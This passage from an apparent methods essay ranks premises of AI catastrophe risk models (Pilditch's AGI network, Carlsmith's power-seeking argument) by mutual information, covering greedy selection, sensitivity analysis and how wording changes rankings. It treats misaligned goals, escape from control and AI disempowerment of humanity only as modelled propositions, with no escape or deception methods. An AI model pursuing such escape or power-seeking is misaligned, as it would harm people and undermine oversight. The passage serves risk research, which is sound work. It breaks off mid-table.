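Viable design ranks below all four of the propositions it is a parent of (power, misaligned goal, escape from control and AGI built). Each of them can be true only if the design is viable, so someone who learns that an AGI has the power to cause a catastrophe, for example, also learns that the design is viable. Pilditch's point that a shared parent tends to matter more than any one of its children is therefore wrong here when the question is the value of learning whether a proposition is true, though it may be right when the question is how much an error in an input would distort the forecast.

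Incentive has a low score for a different reason. When an AGI is dangerous in every other respect, incentive raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 95%. But people most want to build AGI when it looks safe, and the network assigns incentive an 80% probability even when no viable design exists and a catastrophe is impossible. So learning that people have an incentive is weak evidence about whether AGI is dangerous in the other respects.

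### How other measures change the order

The next table scores the same propositions by variance reduction and impact, the expected absolute change in the target's probability.

| Proposition | Share of entropy removed | Share of variance removed | Impact (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 41% | 10.7% | 2.74 |
| Susceptibility | 32% | 6.4% | 2.52 |
| AGI built | 22% | 3.4% | 2.14 |
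| Misaligned goal | 16% | 2.0% | 1.76 |
| Escape from control | 16% | 2.0% | 1.76 |
| Opacity | 8.5% | 1.2% | 1.34 |
| Viable design | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1.10 |
| Feasible build | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1.10 |
| Incentive | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.84 |
| Blindness | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.45 |

Probability gain is zero for all ten propositions. Even learning that an AGI would have power raises the risk only to 12.1%, so "no catastrophe" remains the best guess whatever the answer.

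The share of variance is known in sensitivity analysis as the first-order Sobol index. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of public attitudes, uses it to measure how much each variable in a network matters.

The shares of variance are much smaller than the shares of entropy because the variance of a rare event, P(U) × (1 − P(U)), is almost equal to its probability. The probabilities after each answer must average 1.58%, the original probability, so the average variance can hardly fall. Learning whether susceptibility holds concentrates the whole risk into a fifth of the possible cases, yet 93.6% of the variance remains. Entropy rises steeply just above zero and then flattens, so the same concentration lowers average entropy considerably, by 32%. Shares from the two measures are not comparable, and neither 32% nor 6.4% is the true importance of susceptibility.

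The order changes in only one place. Opacity trails viable design and feasible build by less than 0.000002 bits when ranked by entropy, but is clearly ahead of them by variance and impact. Learning about opacity moves the target's probability up or down by 1.34 percentage points. Learning about the design has a 65% chance of raising it by 0.85 points and a 35% chance of lowering it by 1.58 points, so both the average movement and the average squared movement are smaller for design.

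Design catches up under entropy because a negative answer rules the catastrophe out. A fall from 1.58% to zero has a KL divergence of 0.0229 bits, compared with 0.0131 bits for a fall to 0.23%, the result if the AGI is not opaque. The last 0.23 percentage points therefore account for more than 40% of the divergence for the fall to zero. Whether they deserve so much weight depends on whether the model's zeros are credible. If a catastrophe were still slightly possible without a "viable design", perhaps because a different kind of AI could cause it, design would lose some of this advantage.

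### Overlap between propositions

The shares in the ranking add up to 157%, so the propositions must provide overlapping information. Investigating the top three (power, susceptibility and AGI built) would together remove only 56% of the uncertainty, although their individual shares add up to 95%.

This is because an AGI can have power only if its design is viable and the system is susceptible. If it has power, investigating either condition would reveal nothing new. If it doesn't, the catastrophe is impossible and no further answer matters. Susceptibility, though second in the ranking, is therefore worth exactly zero to someone who already knows whether the AGI has power.

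The chain rule for mutual information accounts for this overlap:

I(U; a, b) = I(U; a) + I(U; b | a).

The last term is the conditional mutual information, the expected further reduction in entropy from learning b after a. For power followed by susceptibility it is zero. For susceptibility followed by design it is

I(U; design | susceptibility) = 0.0796 − 0.0693 = 0.0103 bits,

where 0.0796 is the expected entropy once susceptibility has an answer and 0.0693 is the expected entropy once both do. The total, 0.0477 bits, equals the score for power, since power is simply the combination of the two.

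Design is thus worth slightly more after susceptibility is resolved (0.0103 bits) than alone (0.0099 bits), because a viable design matters only where a system is susceptible. Opacity gains more, rising to 0.0105 bits, so it ranks above design for a researcher who has already resolved susceptibility.

Taking all five roots in a sensible order shows the same effect.

| Order of learning | Score alone (bits) | Added at this step (bits) | Total share of entropy removed |
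|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 0.0373 | 0.0373 | 32% |
| Opacity | 0.0099 | 0.0105 | 41% |
| Viable design | 0.0099 | 0.0107 | 50% |
| Feasible build | 0.0099 | 0.0114 | 60% |
| Blindness | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 61% |

Knowing the state of every root node would still leave 39% of the uncertainty, because the conditional probability tables further down the network don't fully determine each node's state from the states of its parents.

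*Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) shows how to calculate a second Sobol index that includes such interactions. An input's total index is the average variance that remains when every other input is fixed, divided by the overall variance. Suppose the inputs are the five roots, and the output is the target's probability once all five have answers. Susceptibility accounts for 19% of the variance by itself, but its total index is 84%. Opacity goes from 3% to 44%, and design and feasibility from under 3% to 37% each. The five first-order indices sum to only 28%, so interactions produce most of the variation. Blindness has a total index of 8%, which is low but not low enough to justify deleting it from the model without a check.

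### Two worthless answers that settle the question together

Propositions can interact far more strongly than they do in Pilditch's network. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) gives the standard example, the "exclusive or", in which the target is true when exactly one of two propositions is true.

Suppose two rival states each have an independent 50% chance of acquiring a powerful AI. If exactly one succeeds, it starts a war while it has the advantage. Otherwise there is no war. The chance of war is 50%, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Learning whether the first state succeeded leaves that chance at 50%, because war still depends on whether the second succeeds. The same is true of learning only about the second state. Each proposition therefore has zero mutual information with war, although learning both removes the full 1 bit of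 entropy.

A ranking of single propositions would put these two last. A modeller can guard against this by also scoring pairs, which takes 45 calculations for ten propositions. Pilditch's network has no example this extreme, because most of its propositions are requirements that must all hold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds its networks similarly, multiplying the probabilities of the steps an attacker must complete. When a step has several alternative methods, it uses an "or" rule instead. A pair of propositions can then matter more than their individual scores suggest, because the attack fails only if every alternative does.

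### Choosing one proposition at a time

A natural way to choose a set is to take the highest-scoring proposition, recalculate the scores of the others given that its answer will be known, and repeat. This method, called greedy selection, produces the following order in Pilditch's network.

| Step | Choice | Added at this step (bits) | Total share of entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power | 0.0477 | 41% |
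| 2 | AGI built | 0.0183 | 56% |
| 3 | Escape from control | 0.0120 | 67% |
| 4 | Misaligned goal | 0.0122 | 77% |
| 5 | Incentive | 0.0168 | 91% |

The list differs from the ranking of single propositions. Susceptibility is absent, and incentive, which ranks ninth out of ten by itself, adds 14% of the maximum when it comes last. By then the only cases left are those in which a dangerous AGI exists, and the main uncertainty is whether people want to deploy it. The five propositions on the list are the target's parents, so the other five can add nothing. The remaining 9% is randomness in the final table.

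The first three choices happen to be the best possible set of three. They remove 67% of the entropy, compared with 56% for the top three in the single ranking. Other sets do equally well. Susceptibility can replace power without loss if the set also includes AGI built, because a built AGI implies a viable design. This is useful if susceptibility is easier to study.

Greedy selection can fail. In the example of the two rival states, both scores are zero, so there is no basis for picking either proposition. Krause and Guestrin (2009) point out that the method, though popular, has no performance guarantee in general. It does have one when the propositions have diminishing returns, meaning that an answer is never worth more after other answers than before them. They prove that this holds for mutual information if the candidate propositions are independent of each other once the target is known.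 A greedy set then has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. For a set of three, the bound is about 70%.

The condition is more likely to hold for symptoms than for causes. Thermometers in one room might be independent given the room's true temperature, because each has its own random error. The roots of a risk model are causes, and they are usually independent at first but become dependent once the outcome is known. In Pilditch's network, susceptibility has a 20% chance whether or not the design is viable. Given that no catastrophe happens, the chance is 18% if the design is viable and still 20% if not, because a viable design makes the absence of a catastrophe some evidence that the system was safe. The condition therefore fails. As a result, the additions in the table above grow from 0.0120 to 0.0168 bits over the last three steps.

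The method can still work well when the condition fails, though without the guarantee. Krause and Guestrin tested it on temperature sensors in a laboratory and on traffic detectors around San Francisco. Some of their models broke the condition by linking neighbouring sensors directly, and the method still chose useful sensors. They also tested a simpler rule, which picks the sensors that are most uncertain, taken together, regardless of what they reveal about the rest. In the laboratory, five sensors chosen for information gave better predictions than up to twenty chosen for uncertainty. In the traffic data, sensors chosen at random were slightly more informative on average than those chosen for uncertainty. A research agenda that simply collects the most disputed propositions could do just as badly.

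### Updating the ranking after each answer

The greedy table assumes that the researcher picks all the propositions in advance. A researcher who can learn each answer before picking the next proposition should recalculate the ranking after each one. If susceptibility turns out to be false, the target's probability falls to zero and there is nothing left to investigate. If it is true, the risk is 7.9%, and AGI built ranks first with 36% of the remaining entropy, followed by misaligned goal and escape from control with 25% each.

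Schneps, Overill and Lagnado (2018), in *Ranking the Impact of Different Tests on a Hypothesis in a Bayesian Network*, applied this procedure to a real criminal investigation. Hong Kong police had 18 forensic tests for showing that a suspect's computer had shared a pirated film, and earlier researchers had built a network from interviews with 31 digital forensic examiners. One test stood out, with an expected KL divergence of 0.41 on a scale where certainty about guilt would score 1. If that test came back positive, two others overtook the test that had originally ranked second and tied for the next place, with scores of only 0.05. Schneps and colleagues therefore advise against fixing the whole order in advance.

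They also compared the KL ranking with the "tornado" method, which ranks tests by the difference between the probability of guilt after a positive and a negative result. The top test in the KL ranking was not among the eleven that the tornado method selected. Each test had a third possible result, "uncertain", which the tornado method does not use. The two rankings differ less when propositions are true-or-false. In Pilditch's network, the tornado order matches the variance order in the table above.

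Schneps and colleagues suggest stopping when the next test would raise the probability of guilt by less than one percentage point. After eight positive results that probability was 91.5%, and the ten remaining tests could raise it only to 92.5%. This rule works when returns diminish. It is riskier in a model like Pilditch's, where a proposition's score may be small now but larger later. In the example of the rival states, a rule based on single scores would stop immediately.

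*Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) shows conditions under which the greedy method, recalculated after each answer, comes close to the best possible plan even when answers are unreliable. The results depend on how well the possible answers can be distinguished from noise. If they are too hard to distinguish, the method can fail to choose informative tests. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) reports good results from greedy selection on many real machine learning datasets, but those datasets contain many past cases with known outcomes, and no comparable data exist for AI catastrophes.

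### The cost of exact calculation

For eleven true-or-false propositions, a computer can list all 2,048 combinations and add up the probabilities of the relevant ones almost instantly. The list doubles with every additional proposition, and at thirty it has more than a billion entries.

Exact algorithms avoid listing every combination by dividing the network into overlapping groups of closely connected propositions, called cliques, and passing probabilities between them. Scutari shows that the computation needed to calculate entropy this way grows exponentially with the size of the largest clique, but only in proportion to the number of propositions if that size stays the same. A proposition and its parents must share a clique. The target in Pilditch's network has five parents, so the largest clique has at least six propositions and 64 combinations of true and false. The calculation would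 still be manageable for a network of a hundred propositions if no clique had more than six, but it might not be for a much smaller network with dense connections.

Ranking single propositions needs only two runs of such an algorithm, however many propositions there are. One run with nothing fixed gives P(U) and every P(c). Another with the target fixed as true gives every P(c | U). Bayes' rule then supplies

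P(U | c) = P(c | U) × P(U) / P(c),

and the same rule gives P(U | not c), which completes the inputs for each score.

Choosing the best set is much harder. A hundred propositions contain about 75 million possible sets of five, while greedy selection compares only 490 options. Krause and Guestrin report that finding the best set is intractable in general, even in simple networks where probabilities are quick to compute. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than the greedy method's 63% unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. When propositions cost different amounts to investigate, a modified method that compares information per unit of cost can keep the same guarantee, but it needs considerably more computation.

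Random simulation is the usual alternative when exact calculation is too slow. It is easy to program, but Scutari warns that accurate estimates of KL divergence can need very many samples where probabilities are small, as they usually are in AI risk. Only about 158 of 10,000 histories simulated from Pilditch's network would contain a catastrophe. Estimating a conditional entropy to within 0.001 bits with 95% confidence takes about 1.5 million samples by Krause and Guestrin's formula, and an error of 0.001 bits is as large as the entire score for blindness. Their experiments suggest that far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

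*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) names two obstacles to larger networks: the computation required and the work of filling in the probability tables. For a model the size of Pilditch's, only the second is serious. The incentive table alone needs 16 probabilities because incentive has four parents, and a fifth parent would raise that to 32. Pilditch describes the existing values as speculative.

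## Checking what the model's structure and wording do to the ranking

In Pilditch's network, the seven propositions that had to be true for a catastrophe ranked in order from least to most probable. The same happens in any model whose target needs several premises to hold, a common form for arguments about AI risk. A ranking therefore partly reflects the model's structure and the wording of its propositions.

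### Premises that must all be true

Let P be the probability of the target, and p the probability of a premise that the target cannot happen without. As in Pilditch's network, the target's probability is zero if the premise is false and P/p if it is true. Writing h(x) for the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability x, the premise's score is

I = h(P) − p × h(P/p).

All the premises share the same P, so their scores differ only through p. The rate at which the score changes with p is

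dI/dp = log₂ (1 − P/p),

which is always negative. The score falls from 100% of the target's entropy, when the premise is no more probable than the target itself, to zero when the premise is certain. Ranking such premises by information is the same as sorting them from least to most probable, which needs no information theory.

When the target is much less probable than the premise, the score is roughly

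I ≈ P × log₂ (1/p).

If the premises are independent and jointly guarantee the target, P is the product of their probabilities, so the scores add up to roughly P × log₂ (1/P) regardless of the number of premises. A modeller who breaks the argument into more premises without changing P therefore spreads nearly the same total over more premises, which lowers their average score.

The order reverses when any one of several independent events is enough to cause the target. The target then fails only if every event fails, so the formula applies to the failures, and the most probable event ranks first. Suppose an attacker can break into a network by phishing, with a 30% chance of success, or through a software flaw, with a 10% chance. Learning whether the phishing works reduces uncertainty about a break-in by 0.62 bits on average, compared with 0.16 bits for the flaw.

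### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a probability for every premise of an argument of this form. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from having power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The shares in the last column are new calculations from the published probabilities.

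| Premise | What it claims about the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Share of maximum information, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 11% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 5.8% |
| Hard alignment | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 24% |
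| Harmful power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 11% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 24% |
| Catastrophe | That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 1.3% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which has an entropy of 0.292 bits. Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, so these figures are out of date.

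The order follows from the probabilities. The catastrophe premise ranks last only because its probability, 95%, is so high. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought about that premise very much, and he mentions possible grounds for doubting it, such as the chance that the AI systems in control would create a good future. At 60%, it would rank third.

### What the independence assumption does

The formula requires the overall probability of each premise, but Carlsmith's figures are conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, applies to a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. The last column of the table assumes that the figure would be the same in a world where nobody had built such an AI, although it is hard to say what the premise would mean there.

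The appendix to the argument contains evidence against independence. It restates the case in three premises and gives hard alignment a 35% chance instead of 40%, because this version does not assume strong incentives. Incentives have an 80% chance, so the two figures imply that hard alignment has only a 15% chance without them:

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35.

With 35% as its overall probability, hard alignment would have a share of 28% and would no longer tie with disempowerment.

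Two other ways to score the premises use only the conditional figures. A researcher could settle the premises in the order given and stop at the first false one, or read each premise as including all the earlier ones. The wording suggests that reading, since "this disempowerment" refers to something that earlier premises describe.

| Premise | Share added when learned in this order | Share if the premise includes all earlier ones |
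|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 11% | 11% |
| Incentives | 5.9% | 17% |
| Hard alignment | 25% | 43% |
| Harmful power-seeking | 13% | 56% |
| Disempowerment | 39% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 5.3% | 100% |

The last column is the running total of the column before it. Reading the premises this way moves catastrophe from last place to first, because catastrophe then includes the other five premises and is identical to the target.

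Hard alignment and disempowerment both have a 40% probability, but disempowerment resolves more uncertainty when a researcher learns the answers in order. The researcher reaches it only if the first four premises are true, and by then the risk is 38%, which leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty. The same six numbers have now produced three different rankings, so a modeller who publishes a ranking should state whether each premise stands alone, follows the others in sequence or includes them.

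### Splitting and merging premises

Susceptibility ranked second in Pilditch's network, with a probability of 20% and a score of 0.0373 bits. Suppose a modeller splits it into two independent propositions, each with a probability of 44.7%: that an AGI would have "levers" for causing a catastrophe, and that nobody could disconnect them in time. The probability that both are true is still 20%, so the risk of catastrophe is still 1.58%. But each proposition scores 0.0185 bits and ranks joint fifth, behind power, AGI built, misaligned goal and escape from control. Four propositions at 67% each would score 0.0092 bits apiece and also rank below viable design, feasible build and opacity.

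All three versions of the model have the same content. A topic that one modeller describes in a single sentence will tend to rank above an equally important topic that another modeller describes in detail.

Carlsmith's three-premise version shows how merging premises affects the ranking. Its last premise, with a probability of 20%, combines harmful power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe. If the premises are treated as independent, the shares are 11% for feasibility, 27% for hard alignment and 42% for the combined premise. Hard alignment, which tied for first among the six premises, is now clearly second.

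The three-premise version does not require strong incentives, so it should be at least as probable as the six-premise version, but its product is slightly lower, at 4.6% compared with 5.1%. Both round to the 5% that Carlsmith reports, but the discrepancy shows that restating an argument can also change the estimates a person gives. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to lower the overall figure, while a very short list can hide how many things have to go wrong.

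Scoring related propositions as a group removes the effect of splitting. Learning both halves of susceptibility is worth 0.0373 bits, the same as learning the original proposition. A sensible group might be everything that one research project could settle, since the ranking is meant to help people choose between projects. Negating a premise doesn't change the score, because learning that a statement is true is the same as learning that its negation is false. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument this way, with premises on which things go well.

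Different authors rarely divide an argument at the same points. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table that matches Carlsmith's premises to its own claims, and describes the two sets as closely related but not identical. One of its claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Carlsmith's nearest equivalent, an understanding of how power works in the real world, is part of the definition of the systems in his first premise. A line-by-line comparison of the two arguments would therefore match propositions that differ in scope.

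### Overlap with the target

A proposition can also rank highly because it repeats part of the target's definition. If the disempowerment premise were "misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070", it would have a probability of 5.4% and a share of 95%, leaving only whether the disempowerment was a catastrophe uncertain. Such a score is correct but useless for planning research, because nobody could learn whether the proposition was true much before learning whether the catastrophe had happened.

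Pilditch's top-ranked proposition, power, has a milder form of the same problem, because it combines two other propositions in the network and so outranks both. A modeller can look for overlap by asking whether any evidence could settle a proposition while leaving the target in doubt. If no evidence could, the proposition belongs in the model as a step in the calculation, but not in the list of candidates for research.

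### What the model leaves out

A proposition that is not in the model has no score, however important it is. One example is the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI rests on a strong version of this thesis, and that its leading defences do not establish a strong enough version. Carlsmith presents a form of the thesis as the hypothesis at the centre of the worry but does not make it one of the six premises, so doubts about it can affect the model only through the probabilities of those premises, mainly hard alignment and harmful power-seeking.

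Suppose a modeller adds the thesis as a necessary premise with an invented probability of 70%. The overall risk can stay at 5.1%, since the existing probabilities should already allow for the thesis being false. The disputed thesis, previously absent from the ranking, would then be in the middle of it with a share of 9.3%, well ahead of incentives and not far behind feasibility.

Missing routes to the target also distort the ranking. Carlsmith calls the 5% a lower bound because a power-seeking catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for these cases. If other routes have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe whether or not the six premises hold, the total risk becomes 6.1%. The share for each 40% premise then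 falls from 24% to 16%, and the share for each 65% premise from 11% to 7%. The order stays the same, but a third or more of the apparent value disappears because finding a premise false no longer reduces the risk to zero.

### How modellers built networks in 2025 and 2026

Modellers have since tried several ways to build networks faster or on a firmer basis, and the choice of method determines which of these distortions would appear in a ranking. Valentin Meyer's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses language models to extract a network from a written argument. The first stage extracts the propositions and the links between them, which a person can check before the second stage adds probabilities. Both the structure and the numbers depend on what the original author wrote and how the language model interpreted it.

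The thesis's fourth chapter, *Discussion*, describes a typical failure. Given a sentence saying that current methods could achieve alignment but that economic incentives work against safety, the software may extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives without connecting them. A proposition with no connection to the target would score zero, so a missing link can distort the ranking as much as a missing proposition. Meyer argues in defence that few people map such arguments by hand, and that extraction errors often expose real ambiguities in the text.

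Even a careful restatement can change the ranking. The second chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, lists six premises for Carlsmith's argument, taken from an earlier modelling project, with probabilities of 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. The chapter gives the overall probability as about 5%, but the product is 6.4%. The 40% premise concerns instrumental incentives to seek power and is close to the thesis that Carlsmith's own list omits. If the premises are independent, this premise ranks first, with a share of 26%. The final premise, reworded to cover catastrophic outcomes from misaligned power-seeking, has a share of 12%, compared with 1.3% for Carlsmith's final premise.

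Researchers who model the misuse of AI usually start from experts and threat data instead of a written argument. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes breaking a statement about intolerable risk into measurable variables, using literature reviews, past trends and expert opinion to decide how they connect. The numbers would come from tests of AI systems, incident records and experts. The method would treat an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations, larger if the expert is more confident, which real data could then update. A purely illustrative network for phishing connects variables such as an AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious message. The proposed checks for a finished network include whether it covers the whole risk and whether it omits important variables.

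In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a more general procedure, which they have tested mostly on cyberattacks. They choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their example categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a representative selection. They acknowledge a bias towards attacks that have been common in the past. They then work backwards from the harm to identify the steps that must succeed and any alternatives to those steps.

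The numbers come from historical rates, case studies and experts, who make individual estimates, then discuss and revise them. This can take experts up to a month of part-time work per risk model, so Murray and colleagues also ask a language model to make estimates in the role of five different cybersecurity experts. In one check on the human reviewers, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities that an expert was reviewing, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can catch bad numbers, but it comes from one person.

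Their rules for splitting steps also affect rankings by information. They generally keep dividing a step until an expert can estimate each part, unless choosing the parts would introduce more error than it removes. This makes sense for estimating risk, but the steps that experts find hardest to estimate may end up in the most pieces, and each piece of a necessary step scores less than the whole. A ranking of single steps could therefore undervalue the topics that experts understand least.

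Network builders often add a "leak" term, a small probability that the outcome happens through a cause the model does not include. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not covered every route. Setting it to zero inflates the scores of necessary steps, as the 1% example above shows.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 report based on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current models assume their parameters are independent and seldom have good reason to. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose two necessary steps each have a 40% chance of success. If they are independent, learning whether one succeeds removes, on average, 39% of the entropy about whether both do. If the same skill decides both, so that they always succeed or fail together, learning either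 outcome removes all of the entropy, and learning the other adds nothing.

Modellers can represent such a connection by adding the shared cause as a parent, as Meyer and Murray et al. both suggest. This takes more data, however, and the workshop report warns that the added parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

These projects discuss which parts of a model matter most, mainly in terms of sensitivity analysis. Meyer's discussion chapter recommends it for finding which probabilities need to be precise. The phishing paper proposes varying the probabilities of root propositions to see which has the greatest effect, but does not do so. Murray and colleagues come closest to ranking by information, since they want researchers to run the experiments with the highest value of information. They suggest finding the parameter whose uncertainty most raises the upper estimate of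 risk, and the most influential disagreement between experts. Both suggestions concern errors in the probabilities, and neither measures the value of learning whether a proposition is true.

The workshop report neither builds nor ranks a network, but it suggests checking whether the order of importance stays the same when different people supply the inputs, a test that would suit a ranking by information. If the order stays the same, the model is at least internally coherent. The report also recommends comparing several models with different structures, and suggests that agreement on the order of options can matter more than agreement on the size of the risk.

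A modeller could apply the same check to different wordings of one argument. In Carlsmith's case, hard alignment and disempowerment are the top two premises whether the premises are independent or a researcher learns them in order. In the three-premise version, the top two are hard alignment and the combined premise that contains disempowerment. This top two is more trustworthy than any individual share, since the share for disempowerment alone ranges from 24% to 95%.

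## Checking the ranking against uncertain probabilities

Susceptibility ranks first among the roots of Pilditch's network largely because its probability is only 20%, and that figure is an assumption. If such probabilities are uncertain enough to change the order, the ranking is a poor guide to research. A modeller should therefore check how far the probabilities can move before the order changes.

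### Pilditch's simulation

Pilditch's simulation reruns the network 10,000 times for each year, drawing each uncertain input from a range. The root propositions in 2070 have a standard deviation of 14.16 percentage points, so about two thirds of the values for viable design lie between roughly 50% and 80%. In the other tables, most of the uncertain entries have a standard deviation of 10 points and the rest have 5. The zeros that follow from logic stay fixed.

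The simulation's average risk for 2070 is 1.68%, slightly above the 1.58% from fixed inputs. The difference is too large to be chance, since an average of 10,000 draws should be accurate to within about 0.03 points. A likely cause is the handling of negative draws, which are not valid probabilities. Discarding them or setting them to zero raises the average. A bell curve centred on 20% with this spread has about 8% of its draws below zero, and one centred on 1% with a standard deviation of 5 points, as for one of the incentive entries, has 42%.

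The essay doesn't break down the simulation's margin of 1.25 percentage points by input. The next table does this for the roots, using new calculations from the published inputs. The second column shows how much the risk changes when a root's probability changes by one standard deviation.

| Root proposition | Change in risk (percentage points) | Learning whether it is true (bits) | Learning its exact probability (bits) |
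|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 1.12 | 0.0373 | 0.0058 |
| Opacity | 0.38 | 0.0099 | 0.0007 |
| Viable design | 0.34 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 |
| Feasible build | 0.34 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 |
| Blindness | 0.13 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

If only the roots vary, susceptibility produces 66% of the variance in the risk estimate. Every entry in the other tables has a much smaller effect. The most influential of these is the chance that people want to deploy an AGI that is dangerous in every respect but opaque. A one-standard-deviation change in it moves the risk by 0.17 points, more than a similar change in blindness does, so a modeller with time to refine one more number would gain more from the incentive entry than from the blindness root.

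### Why the spread does not affect the scores

The mutual information scores don't reflect any of this spread, just as Pilditch's two groups of 100 experts had the same score. This is because the probability of any complete combination of answers is a product of one entry from each table. If the entries vary independently, the average of that product equals the product of the averages. The average inputs then give the correct P(c), P(U) and P(U | c) for someone who is unsure of the inputs, and those three numbers determine the score.

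The argument fails when the inputs vary together. Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when two steps both succeed. Half of the forecasters give each step a 20% chance, and the other half give each step 80%. Multiplying the average estimates, 50% for each step, gives a 25% risk. But the first group's estimates imply a 4% risk and the second group's imply 64%, which average to 34%. Learning whether one step succeeds then removes 51% of the entropy, compared with 38% if the estimates were independent, because success at one step is also evidence for the higher estimate of the other.

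Forecasters who are pessimistic about one step of an AI risk argument may well be pessimistic about the rest, so treating the probabilities as independent is a simplification. A modeller who suspects a shared cause should calculate the result for each set of inputs and then average the results, rather than average each input first.

### Learning a fact and learning its probability

A researcher who discovers that the right probability for susceptibility is 40% still does not know whether the system is susceptible. The table's last two columns separate these discoveries. When the target depends on a root's probability in a straight line, as it does here, the value of learning the exact probability is approximately

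I ≈ (g × SD)² / [2 ln 2 × P(U) × (1 − P(U))]

where g is the gap between the target's probability when the proposition is true and when it is false, and SD is the standard deviation of the uncertain probability. For susceptibility this is

(0.0788 × 0.1416)² / (1.386 × 0.0155) = 0.0058 bits,

less than a sixth of the 0.0373 bits from learning the fact. The formula is an approximation, but a full calculation with a beta distribution, a curve that stays between 0% and 100%, gives almost the same answer, 0.0057 bits.

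The value of learning the probability can never exceed the value of learning the fact, because the probability gives information about the catastrophe only through what it implies about the fact. The two values are equal only when the true probability must be either 0% or 100%. For an average of 20%, that would mean a standard deviation of 40 points, well above Pilditch's 14.16.

Any study of susceptibility that has no separate bearing on the catastrophe can likewise be expected to provide at most 0.0373 bits, and research that only improves the estimate will provide less. The last column is a more realistic guide for a research group that expects to finish with a better probability rather than an answer. Susceptibility leads opacity by nearly nine to one in that column, compared with less than four to one for learning the facts.

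### Testing whether the order holds

The simplest test is to change one input and recalculate every score. The next table does this for susceptibility.

| Probability of susceptibility | Risk of catastrophe | Susceptibility (bits) | Viable design (bits) | Opacity (bits) | Susceptibility's rank among the roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.0373 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | First |
| 50% | 3.9% | 0.0406 | 0.0251 | 0.0253 | First |
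| 65% | 5.1% | 0.0329 | 0.0329 | 0.0332 | Tied with design and feasibility, just behind opacity |
| 70% | 5.5% | 0.0294 | 0.0355 | 0.0359 | Fourth of five |

Raising the probability to 50% slightly increases susceptibility's score, because the overall risk rises and there is more entropy to remove. But the other roots' scores rise faster and catch up at about 65%, which is more than three standard deviations above Pilditch's estimate. Someone who thinks modern societies are already highly exposed to an AGI could reasonably put the probability that high, and another root would then be the most informative.

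Changing one input at a time can miss cases where several inputs are wrong at once. A more thorough test has four steps:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain input from its range, leaving the logical zeros alone.
2. Calculate the mutual information of every proposition with those values.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. For each pair of propositions, count how often one scores higher than the other.

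Counting how often each proposition ranks above another is more useful than averaging ranks because it shows which parts of the order are reliable. Some of these counts need no simulation in Pilditch's network. A catastrophe requires both a susceptible system and a viable design, so the less probable of the two scores higher, whatever the other inputs are. If the estimates follow independent beta distributions with Pilditch's averages and standard deviations, susceptibility is less probable than viability, and so ranks above it, in about 98% of draws. Susceptibility ranks above opacity in about 99%.

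Viable design and feasible build have identical ranges, so each outranks the other in half the draws. Opacity outranks each of them in close to half. The three roots should share second place, and their printed order, which depended on a difference of less than 0.000002 bits, is meaningless. Blindness ranks last in nearly every draw.

Some pairs never change places in the ranking. Power requires susceptibility, so it can't be more probable than susceptibility, and it scores at least as high in every draw. AGI built likewise always scores at least as high as viable design and feasible build. This stability comes from how the model defines its propositions, so it isn't evidence that their probabilities are well estimated.

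If the inputs come from several forecasters, the program can sample all of one forecaster's answers together, which preserves the correlations between answers that come from that person's optimism or pessimism.

### Parameter sensitivity

Modellers often use a different measure, the change in the target for a small change in one input. For a root proposition, this gradient is the gap g. It does not depend on how likely the proposition is to be true, so it can rank propositions very differently from mutual information. The next table compares two invented propositions for a target with a 1% probability.

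| Proposition | Chance it is true | Target if true | Target if false | Gradient | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
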